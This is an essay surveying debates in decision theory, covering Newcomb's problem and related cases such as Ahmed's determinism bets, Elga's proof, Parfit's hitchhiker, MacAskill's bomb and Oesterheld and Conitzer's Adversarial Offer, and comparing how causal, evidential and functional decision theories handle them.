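Topper's description of FDT suggests a better solution. While the agent is calculating, it doesn't know the output of its decision function, so every option seems possible to it. It can therefore have an accurate description of its decision procedure without assigning any option zero probability. This works only if the agent can't predict its decision before making it. An agent that tries to predict its decision may find a spurious proof about what it would get by acting differently.

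Another objection to including the procedure is that it leads to a regress. If the player's model contains the player, it contains her model, which contains her again, and so on. Kleene's recursion theorem shows that this is harmless for descriptions. A program can have a full description of itself without storing a smaller copy inside it, because it can reconstruct its own text.

The regress is more serious if the agent tries to run the model. To simulate every step of its own reasoning, it would have to simulate the simulation too, and so on, so it would never reach a decision. Aryal and colleagues make the related point that the world contains the agent and other systems at least as complicated, so no manageable set of hypotheses can include a complete description of the world.

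But useful models leave most things out. In Sjölander's model, an EDT player needs only two correct averages, one for each act. CDT's causal graphs are no more complete. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an accurate description of an agent would consist of transistors or neurons, and that someone has to decide which of them make up the single node called "the act". This is difficult if, for example, the agent runs on several machines at once. The regress therefore counts against a complete model of oneself, which neither design requires.

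### Probabilities for one's own acts

A stronger form of the objection is that a deliberating agent should not have any probabilities for her own acts. Isaac Levi's slogan for this was "deliberation crowds out prediction". In his view, someone who regards herself as free to choose an act cannot also estimate how likely she is to choose it. Spohn had made it a principle in 1977 that an adequate model of a decision contains no probabilities for the acts. If they are right, the player can't treat her procedure as an uncertain variable, because probabilities for different procedures would imply probabilities for her acts.

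Both philosophers appealed to bets. If someone offers the player a bet that she will take one box, she can accept it and then take one box to win. The odds she will accept depend on how much she would mind one-boxing, so they don't measure how likely she thinks it is.

Spohn's later argument for one-boxing uses a model of how acts come about. This is compatible with his principle if the principle applies to the player's decision rather than her act. She then assigns no probabilities to how she will decide, but she can still use her model to work out what each decision would cause.

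Joyce replied to Levi in 2002 that CDT does not require an agent to predict her own acts. In Newcomb's problem, the more likely the player thinks she is to take one box, the better both options look to her, but two-boxing always looks $1,000 better than one-boxing. A CDT player can therefore choose without estimating what she will do.

Joyce also rejects the argument about bets. If a bet on her own action gives someone a reason to act so that she wins, it measures her belief poorly, but she may still have the belief. He thinks that to decide anything, agents need beliefs about what they will do. By deciding to take one box, a player comes to believe that she will, and this belief helps make itself true. That difference from an ordinary prediction is why it seems strange that a free agent could have such a belief.

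Joyce seems to have the stronger argument, at least for CDT, because causalists need these probabilities in other problems, such as the choice between Damascus and Aleppo. Fusco gives another example. A very good predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she expected the agent to be there tonight, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected the agent there instead. If the agent gives herself a 0.75 chance of staying in Hoboken, staying is worth $7.50 and going to Secaucus is worth $3.75. Once she is more than 40% sure of going to Secaucus, going is worth more than staying.

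In Skyrms's version of CDT, the agent repeatedly raises the probability of any act that looks better than her current average and lowers the others. Starting from 0.75, she becomes certain of staying in Hoboken and gets $10. Fusco's version also permits her to set off for Secaucus, because by the time she arrives she will be confident that going there was best. An agent without probabilities for her own acts could not reason in either of these ways.

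### Supposing a different act in a deterministic world

In a deterministic world, an agent who supposes that she acts differently must also suppose that the past was different, that the laws of nature are different, or that the same past and laws don't lead to the act they in fact lead to.

Ahmed devised bets that exploit this. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, gives one of them with these payoffs:

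| | Yesterday's state and the actual laws rule out raising her hand | They do not |
|---|---|---|
| Raise her hand | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Keep it down | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

The agent is certain that determinism is true. If she raises her hand, the past and the laws did not rule it out, so she loses $1. If she keeps it down, she wins $1, which is obviously better. But a CDT agent assigns some probability p to the left-hand column and holds it fixed, since she can't affect what happened yesterday. She values raising her hand at 11p − 1 dollars and keeping it down at 11p − 10 dollars, so she raises it and loses $1.

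She holds the column fixed because she lets the laws differ when she supposes a different act. According to Lewis, the closest world in which she acts differently has the same past until shortly before the act, when a small "miracle" breaks the actual laws. Some philosophers prefer to keep the laws and let the past differ. An agent who does this keeps her hand down and wins the dollar. But Kment shows that the bet can be rewritten so that this agent loses too. The new bet asks whether the laws, together with the universe's actual state yesterday, rule out raising her hand. Supposing a different past makes no difference to a claim about the actual one, so this agent also holds the columns fixed, raises her hand and loses.

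The philosopher Adam Elga turned the difficulty into a proof in 2022. In Fusco's presentation, the agent is very confident in a deterministic theory of the laws, called D. She faces two problems, each a choice between raising her hand and keeping it down. In the first, she bets on D by raising her hand or against D by keeping it down, for equal prizes. The second is a version of Newcomb's problem. She gets $1,000,000 if H is true, where H is the proposition that the world began in a state that would lead her, under D, to raise her hand. She also gets $1,000 if she keeps her hand down.

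A causalist wants to raise her hand in the first problem, because D is probably true, and to keep it down in the second, because she can't change how the world began. Elga assumes that a supposition never combines D with a past that leads, under D, to a different act. The probabilities then have this form:

| | D and H | D, not H | H, not D | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing she raises her hand | a | 0 | b | c |
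| Supposing she keeps it down | 0 | e | d | f |

The letters stand for positive numbers. The proof has three steps:

1. Raising her hand is better in the first problem only if a is greater than d + f.
2. Keeping it down is better in the second problem only if (a + b) − d is less than 0.001, the ratio of the prizes. A causalist would keep it down however small the lesser prize was, so a + b can be no greater than d.
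3. It follows that d + f is less than a, and that a is at most d − b. So f + b is less than zero, which is impossible.

Fusco replies that the agent need not use the same probabilities in both problems. The prizes change how likely she thinks she is to raise her hand, and that changes how likely she thinks H is. She can start from one set of probabilities, then become confident of raising her hand in the first problem and of keeping it down in the second. Elga's proof shows only that no single set of probabilities at the time of choice supports both choices.

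This reply seems incomplete, because a change in probabilities doesn't explain why the agent supposes things differently in the two problems. Suppose she has become almost certain that she will raise her hand in the first problem. To prefer raising it, she must think that D would still be true if she kept it down, so the past would have to be different. In the second problem, she is almost certain that she will keep her hand down. To prefer that, she must think that H would still be false if she raised it, so D would have to be false. Fusco denies that her approach has to say whether the past or D would be different, and the agent could perhaps hold fixed whatever the payoff depends on. But if the agent faces both problems at once, the payoff depends on both D and H, and she can't hold both fixed.

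Joyce has a blunter reply, which Fusco also discusses. If D is true, one of the agent's options is impossible, although she doesn't know which. She therefore has no real decision to make, and decision theory can ignore the possibility that D is true, even if it is very probable. The causalist then only has to consider what to do if D is false, which is easy. The drawback is that she ignores nearly everything she believes about her situation.

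Kment revises CDT instead. In his view, an agent should hold fixed every fact that her decision doesn't causally affect, including the laws, and evaluate an act on the assumption that those facts allow it. So she first discards every possibility in which those facts rule the act out. In the bet about raising her hand, when she considers raising her hand, she discards the whole left-hand column and sees that she would lose $1.

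This rule agrees with EDT if the agent is certain that unaffected facts settle what she does, and with CDT if she is certain that they don't. If she is uncertain, the value of an act is a weighted average of its values under the two theories. A player in Newcomb's problem should therefore take one box if she is sure that the past and the laws determine her choice, and both boxes if she is sure that they don't.

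The first group is in effect much larger than it sounds. Suppose a player thinks her choice may be predetermined, and that if it is, one-boxing and two-boxing are equally likely. If the predictor is 99% accurate when choices are predetermined, one-boxing has the higher value under Kment's rule once she puts the chance of predetermination above about 0.2%. Few people are more than 99.8% confident that their choices aren't predetermined, so the rule would lead most people to take one box.

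Kment accepts a strange consequence of the rule, which is that it can require an agent to deny a theory she thinks is probably true. For example, an agent has to say whether a deterministic theory L is true, and wants only to be right. She thinks there is a 60% chance that L is true and determines that she will deny it, a 10% chance that L is true and determines that she will assert it, and a 30% chance that L is false and nothing determines what she will say. She is therefore 70% confident in L. But to evaluate asserting L, she discards the first possibility, which leaves a 1 in 4 chance that L is true. To evaluate denying it, she discards the second, which leaves a 1 in 3 chance that L is false. Denying L has the higher chance of being right on this calculation, so the rule requires her to deny it.

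If an agent's model includes her decision procedure, then when she considers a different choice, she can hold the past and the laws fixed and suppose that the mathematics is different. An FDT agent would win Ahmed's bet this way, since she thinks she controls what the past implies about her hand.

Soares and Fallenstein have an example that makes such suppositions seem less absurd. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP, which roughly says that if a computer can check the solutions to a type of problem quickly, it can also find them quickly. If P = NP were true, much of the encryption on the internet might fail. It seems we could still say this after someone proved P = NP false. This example is a better precedent for FDT than mathematicians' reasoning about open conjectures, because the person making the supposition knows it is false.

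Soares and Fallenstein nevertheless find it hard to say what the supposition involves. If a deterministic algorithm returned a different output from the one it does return, some laws of logic would have to fail. They ask which laws would fail, and what would then happen to other algorithms and other logical truths. They aren't sure that these questions are meaningful, or that any satisfactory general method could answer them.

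## Whether ending up richer shows that a theory is right

Many one-boxers would rather not argue about impossible suppositions. They point out that one-boxers leave with a fortune and two-boxers do not. Philosophers call this the "why ain'cha rich?" argument. On the standard numbers it goes:

1. One-boxers win $990,000 on average, and two-boxers win $11,000.
2. Every player cares only about the money and knows these averages before choosing.
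3. If players with the same aim can foresee that the people who choose a certain option end up much better off, it is rational to choose that option.
4. Therefore it is rational to take only the opaque box.

Premises 1 and 2 are stipulated by the problem, so a causalist has to reject premise 3. The smoking lesion case gives her a good reason to. Abstainers in that case also average $990,000 and smokers $11,000, so premise 3 implies that smokers should give up a habit that does them no harm.

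### What the two-boxers could have had

Gibbard and Harper drew a different conclusion from the fact that two-boxers end up poorer. They argued that if someone predicts behaviour very well and pays people for predicted irrationality, then "irrationality will be richly rewarded". Lewis gave much the same reply in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), arguing that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million in front of them when they chose.

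On this view, a fair comparison is between players who face the same boxes. In the first example, 500 of the 1,000 players have a full box. Of these, 495 take it alone and get $1,000,000, while 5 take both boxes and get $1,001,000. Of the 500 with an empty box, 5 take it alone and get nothing, while 495 take both and get $1,000. Whatever is in the box, the two-boxers get $1,000 more. Their overall average is lower only because nearly all of them faced an empty box.

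Joyce has a two-boxer called Rachel give the reply in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes. Irene, who took one box and is rich, asks whether Rachel wishes she were more like Irene. Rachel admits that she does, because the predictor would then have left her a million. But she is wishing for Irene's options, which she can do without approving of Irene's choice.

Gibbard and Harper also used the transparent version of the problem against evidentialists. When both boxes are transparent, EDT recommends taking both, yet nearly all the millionaires are people who would leave the visible $1,000. An evidentialist who accepts premise 3 would have to reject EDT. Defenders of FDT and UDT can use the argument more consistently, since they leave the $1,000 in both versions.

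Lewis considered whether a causalist could respond with a case in which followers of EDT end up poorer because a predictor rewards whatever choice EDT calls irrational. He concluded that such a case contradicts itself, because if the predictor convincingly announces that he has already rewarded a certain choice, making that choice becomes good news and EDT recommends it. So a causalist can't simply say that every theory has its own Newcomb's problem.

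### Problems that depend only on the decision

Yudkowsky tries to specify when ending up richer is evidence of having chosen well. He agrees that some problems are unfair, such as one in which a predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who follows a certain theory, whatever they would choose.

He therefore restricts the argument to decision-determined problems, in which the only property of an agent that the payoff rule may use is what she chooses in the decisions she actually faces at some point in the problem. Newcomb's problem qualifies because its rule uses the player's choice, first when the predictor fills the box and again when she takes her winnings, but not her theory, genes or name.

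Yudkowsky looks at the rule rather than the record of past results, because a record can be misleading. Suppose everyone who took vaccine A was ill for a week, and everyone who took vaccine B was ill for a month. Everyone who took B had a certain gene, and someone without it would have been ill for only a day after taking B. In the record, people who took the same vaccine did equally well, but a person who knows she lacks the gene should still take B.

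The restriction rules out the predictor who hates a theory. It also rules out the smoking lesion, where the chance of cancer depends on the lesion and not on what the agent decides, so the restricted argument no longer implies that anyone should stop smoking. It also rules out Newcomb's problem as Nozick first stated it, because his rule about coin tosses treats two one-boxers differently according to how they decided.

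Causal decision theorists do best on a narrower class, which Yudkowsky calls action-determined problems. In these, the payoff depends only on acts that the agent has already performed. He then describes an imaginary agent called Gloria, who works out what happens to people who make each choice and makes the choice with the best result. If she knows the rule of a decision-determined problem, no agent can systematically do better than she does. (UDT does not always match her, as Kosoy's anti-Newcomb problem shows.)

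Schwarz thinks standards of this kind beg the question. Yudkowsky and Soares claim FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems. A problem is fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her actual and counterfactual behaviour in that problem. A causalist will say Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the player can't control. An evidentialist will take "depends" to mean evidential dependence, and on that reading EDT often does better. MacAskill makes a similar objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Each camp thinks its own recommendation has the higher expected utility, so counting wins in the classic cases assumes an answer to the dispute.

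Yudkowsky's best reply is that decision-determined problems are not tricks devised to embarrass causalists. He adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a driver finds a man stranded in the desert. In Yudkowsky's version, rescuing him would cost the driver $20 in food and petrol. The man has no money with him but promises to pay her $100 once he is home. He will gain nothing by paying once he is there, so if he is a selfish follower of CDT, he will not pay. The driver is good at reading faces, so she can see this and leaves him there. She does this because she wants to make a profit, not to reward irrationality.

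A causalist can explain why someone would pay to protect his reputation, because paying affects his reputation. The same explanation doesn't work if a driver has already judged his promise to pay by whether he blushed, because paying later can't change the blush. Yudkowsky argues that if an agent has even a very slight tendency to give himself away, the problem is no longer in the class where CDT does best.

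The hitchhiker case counters the complaint that the predictor is persecuting rational people. The driver would rescue a causalist who was going to pay, just as Newcomb's predictor would give a million to a causalist who was going to one-box. But the case doesn't establish premise 3, because action-determined problems also treat all theories alike, and a causalist can say that those are the problems in which results measure how well an agent chooses. Yudkowsky claims that a causal decision theorist who expects to meet decision-determined problems will wish she were more like Gloria, but he doesn't claim to have shown that CDT is irrational.

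### Act, disposition and program

Rachel has already admitted to a wish of this kind. A causalist can say so without contradiction because one can evaluate an act, a disposition to act, or the program that a machine runs, and these evaluations need not agree:

| What is evaluated | Question | Causalist | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | What should a player do once the boxes are in front of her? | Take both | Take one |
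| Disposition | What sort of player is it best to be when the predictor examines her? | A one-boxer | A one-boxer |
| Program | What should a builder install before the predictor examines the machine? | A program that one-boxes | A program that one-boxes |

The causalist uses the same rule in every row, because a disposition or program that exists before the examination can cause the predictor to fill the box, but the later act can't.

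Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, describes how a rational player could carry this out. Suppose she hears about the game before the forecast and can bind herself by turning her future self into an automaton that is sure to take one box. Everyone agrees that she should do so. When the time comes, she doesn't decide to take one box but carries out the earlier plan, without considering what she now knows or wants. Schwarz can therefore say that a rational agent may end up one-boxing, although no agent can rationally decide to one-box.

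MacAskill generalises the idea by proposing that CDT be used to evaluate acts, characters, rules and anything else. He compares a theory of right action to the rule that checkmate wins a game of chess. A player who thought only of checkmate would lose, so good players follow advice such as not bringing the queen out too early. Under his proposal, one can say that defecting in a prisoner's dilemma is the right act and that a person who cooperates has the better character, if others can tell what sort of person she is or she will play again.

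He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares conflate these evaluations. They write that parents would be glad to hear that their daughter follows FDT, and that it would be strange to hide decision theory textbooks from her for fear that she would adopt the "correct" theory and do worse. MacAskill replies that what a parent should hope for depends on the circumstances. If the predictor died long ago, and a parent knows what is in the opaque box while the daughter does not, the parent should hope that she takes both boxes. If people burn followers of FDT at the stake, the parent should hope that she follows any other theory. The best procedure for a person would consist mostly of rough rules, since no brain could do the calculations that CDT, EDT or FDT requires at every moment.

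A builder who doesn't know which problems the machine will face has a harder choice than the table suggests. Schwarz illustrates this with a game he calls Newcomb's Revenge. It uses the same two boxes, but the demon puts a million dollars in the opaque one if it predicts that the player would two-box in the original problem, and nothing if it predicts that the player would one-box there. Everyone should take both boxes in this game. If they do, and the demon is right 99% of the time, players who would two-box in the original problem average $991,000, and those who would one-box average $11,000.

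The one-boxing disposition gains $979,000 in Newcomb's problem and loses $980,000 in Newcomb's Revenge. A builder who thought the two games equally likely would do slightly better to install a program that two-boxes in both. Schwarz doesn't see why his demon is any less fair than the original predictor. Yudkowsky's definition does distinguish the two, because the demon rewards a choice that the player may never have to make. But if Gloria is certain to play both games once, the pair is decision-determined, and she would two-box in both. She would then expect $1,002,000, compared with $1,001,000 if she one-boxed in the original game.

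A reader replied to Schwarz that people often judge others' character when deciding whether to trust them, whereas vengeful demons are rare. That seems right, and is a good reason to want to be trustworthy. Schwarz answered that real people care about integrity, morality and each other, as well as money. In his earlier post *On Functional Decision Theory*, he says that for a world like ours he would design a CDT agent that cares what happens to others. Such an agent would give away its token in the exchange between copies, because the token is worth more to its copy. Likewise, a CDT agent proud enough to prefer mutual ruin would refuse to pay a blackmailer. Schwarz's agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks almost nobody in our world will ever face it.

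Demski thinks these evaluations should agree, so that the best decision procedure follows the best policy and the best policy consists of the best acts. In many of the problems that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, CDT and EDT agents who could choose a procedure for later use would choose FDT, whereas an FDT agent would keep its own. This is an attractive feature of FDT, but a causalist can do without it, much as a utilitarian can accept that some people do more good if they never think about utilitarianism. She then has to accept a theory of rational choice that sometimes advises people to make sure they won't follow it.

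### The bomb

MacAskill devised a case in which following the best policy looks terrible. The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. Left contains a live bomb, which will burn her to death if she takes it. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb in Left after predicting that she would take Right. Had the predictor expected her to take Left, both boxes would be empty. The predictor is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note saying that she was expected to take Right. She has a happy life, and nobody will ever predict her behaviour again.

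CDT and EDT both tell her to pay the $100. FDT tells her to take Left, because if her function's output were "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have returned "Left" too, and there would be no bomb. The possibilities are as follows, assuming that the simulation also saw a bomb:

| What she does on seeing a bomb | Predictor right | Predictor wrong (1 in 10²⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes Left | No bomb, pays nothing | Bomb, burns to death |
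| Takes Right | Bomb, pays $100 | No bomb, pays nothing |

Suppose she values her life at V dollars. Before she looks, the expected cost is V/10²⁴ dollars for the policy of taking Left and almost exactly $100 for the policy of taking Right. Taking Left is the better policy unless V is more than about 10²⁶. People accept far greater risks than this to save $100.

MacAskill objects that she is no longer taking a risk, since she can see the bomb. He proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain what each option would give her should choose the best one. An agent who is sure what is in both boxes doesn't need a theory of expected utility, and he thinks any theory on which she should choose to burn is unacceptable.

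Demski defends FDT by pointing out that, in MacAskill's own description of the problem, people who would take Left almost never see a bomb. He compares someone who complains about having seen one to a gambler who took a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favor, lost, and now calls the bet foolish. Demski thinks that anyone who poses a decision problem should also say how agents come to be in it, and that one should judge a policy by how well it does over that whole process.

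MacAskill was not convinced that prior probabilities should matter. Suppose someone used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches, but has since tasted both kinds and found that she prefers hummus. He argued that the avocado sandwich is better according to her prior, but she should obviously choose hummus. Demski replied convincingly that the policy with the highest expected utility according to her prior is to taste both and then choose whichever she likes more. Updating leads to the same choice here, as it does in most ordinary cases. The two approaches disagree about the bomb because the predictor's behaviour depends on what the agent would do after seeing one.

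The comparison with the gambler is less convincing. A gambler who has lost a bet has no further choice to make, but the woman with the bomb can still save her life for $100. MacAskill says that an agent's results in other possible worlds are not a compelling test of her choice. Schwarz says the same about a blackmail case in which a victim can avoid ruin by paying $1. Under FDT, the victim should refuse, because people who refuse seldom receive threats. Schwarz replies that this victim has already received one, so "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He thinks that how an agent got into a situation is generally irrelevant to what she should do in it.

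One of FDT's defenders suggested that the victim can't be sure she is real, because she might be the hypothetical victim the blackmailer is thinking about. In that case, her refusal would prevent the threat. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. A simulated victim could make the same claim, but not every prediction involves a simulation that has thoughts.

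Yudkowsky warned against this kind of objection in 2010, because people who reject any theory whose advice looks absurd under the one they already hold can never change their minds. He wanted them to compare the results that different agents get. But in the bomb case, people disagree about which results to compare. Agents who would take Left do better among everyone the predictor ever examined, but agents who take Right do better among those who can see a bomb. Schwarz prefers to test theories across a wide range of problems, however those problems arose, but admits he can't prove this test is better.

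Some of MacAskill's readers thought the case was underdescribed because it doesn't say what the simulation saw. If the simulation saw an empty Left box, it would have taken that box, since it is free. A real bomb would then show that the predictor had made a mistake, and even a UDT agent would take Right. If the simulation saw a bomb, then an agent looking at one can't tell whether she is the simulation. She might still reason selfishly that if she is the simulation, she will vanish whatever she does, and if she is real, she should take Right. UDT can't recommend this, because it gives no special weight to the person who is choosing.

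Another reader remarked that anyone who sees the bomb has more probably been misinformed about the predictor. Suppose the agent values her life at $10 million and suspects that the predictor may be a fraud who puts a bomb in Left for everyone. The expected cost of taking Left is then $10 million multiplied by the probability of fraud, which exceeds the $100 cost of Right if that probability is above 1 in 100,000. Under FDT, she should therefore take Left and burn only if she is almost perfectly certain that an incredible story about the predictor is true.

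### Paying a dollar for 75 cents

Causalists can say that the million was never available to two-boxers in Newcomb's problem. They have more trouble with Adversarial Offer, a case from Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021) in which the agent could have kept her money by doing nothing.

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take at most one. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she expected the buyer to refuse. Both believe that her forecast is right with probability 0.75, and the buyer can't randomise in a way she fails to predict. The box the buyer chooses contains money only if the seller was wrong, so it is worth 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average. A buyer who pays $1 for it therefore loses an average of $0.25 to the seller.

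EDT and FDT tell the buyer to refuse. To see what CDT recommends, let p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's probabilities that the seller expected box 1 or box 2 to be chosen, and let p₀ be the probability that she expected a refusal. Then:

1. These probabilities sum to 1.
2. Box 1 contains money if the seller expected a refusal or the choice of box 2, so the probability of this is p₀ + p₂. For box 2 it is p₀ + p₁.
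3. These two figures sum to 1 + p₀, which is at least 1, so at least one of the boxes has a probability of 0.5 or more of containing money.
4. CDT holds this probability fixed when it evaluates a purchase. It therefore values that box at 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 or more.
5. Refusing is worth nothing, so a CDT agent buys a box.

The second box is essential because a buyer offered only one might be confident that it was empty and keep her dollar. With two boxes, she knows that at least one contains $3, whatever the seller predicted. Once she has paid, however, she agrees with the seller that the box she chose is probably empty.

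In a longer version, the seller makes the forecast on Sunday and schedules the offer for Tuesday. On Monday, the seller proposes to cancel Tuesday's offer for $0.20. The buyer knows that she will follow CDT on Tuesday and expects to lose $0.25 if she does, so she pays. She has then lost $0.20 for certain, although she could have refused both offers and lost nothing. Philosophers call a set of deals that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

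Causalists have several replies, most of which Oesterheld and Conitzer anticipate. One is that no seller could predict a CDT agent well enough. But the seller needs only a slight advantage over guessing. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put any amount between $2 and about $2.22 in the boxes and make a profit. People are predictable enough for this in similar games. By October 2020, an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors had played about 2.2 million rounds against humans and won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has its source code, she can predict it perfectly.

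An unpredictable coin would help the buyer, but a CDT agent never strictly prefers tossing the coin to choosing a box outright. The seller can also empty both boxes if she sees the buyer toss a coin. A CDT buyer will then choose a box directly, as before, because tossing the coin would cause the buyer to lose the money.

A causalist might instead defend the purchase on the grounds that, whatever the seller forecast, buying one of the boxes would be better than refusing. But a sensible agent sometimes takes an option that she knows isn't the best. If someone offers her two unmarked pills, one that cures a cold and one that kills, she should take neither, even though taking the cure would be better, because she can't tell which is which. The buyer likewise doesn't know which box is empty. Her choice of a box is evidence that it is the empty one, but under CDT she must ignore this evidence until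 she has paid.

The Monday payment is also hard to excuse as a response to changed circumstances. In Newcomb's problem, a causalist who would bind herself early but two-box later can say that she lost her influence over the opaque box when the predictor examined her. Here the seller made the forecast before either decision, and nothing relevant happens between Monday and Tuesday. The buyer evaluates her choice differently only because it has become her present one.

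Schemes that exploit CDT agents are not by themselves an argument for EDT, because EDT agents can be exploited too. The predictor who sends letters about termites collects $1,000 from every EDT agent whose house has no termites. FDT agents neither pay the predictor nor buy the seller's boxes.

A causalist who wants to keep two-boxing could revise CDT to permit only ratifiable choices, which are those that still look best once the agent is sure she will make them. None of the three options in Adversarial Offer passes this test, because a buyer who is sure she will buy one box prefers the other, and a buyer who is sure she will refuse expects both boxes to contain money. Another revision is to follow whatever policy CDT would have chosen before the first decision. This prevents the payment on Monday but not the purchase in the original offer, which involves only one decision. It also has the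 strange result that deciding whether to eat a peppermint can change what a player should do in Newcomb's problem. If she has to make that decision on Thursday, before the predictor examines her on Friday, she should take one box on Saturday. Without that earlier decision, her first decision comes after the examination, so she should take both.

Oesterheld and Conitzer find a revision based on imprecise probabilities more promising. The buyer considers several probability distributions, including one under which box 1 is probably empty and another under which box 2 probably is, and judges each option by the distribution that is worst for it. Each purchase then seems likely to lose money, so she refuses both boxes. She still two-boxes in Newcomb's problem, because it is worth $1,000 more under every distribution.
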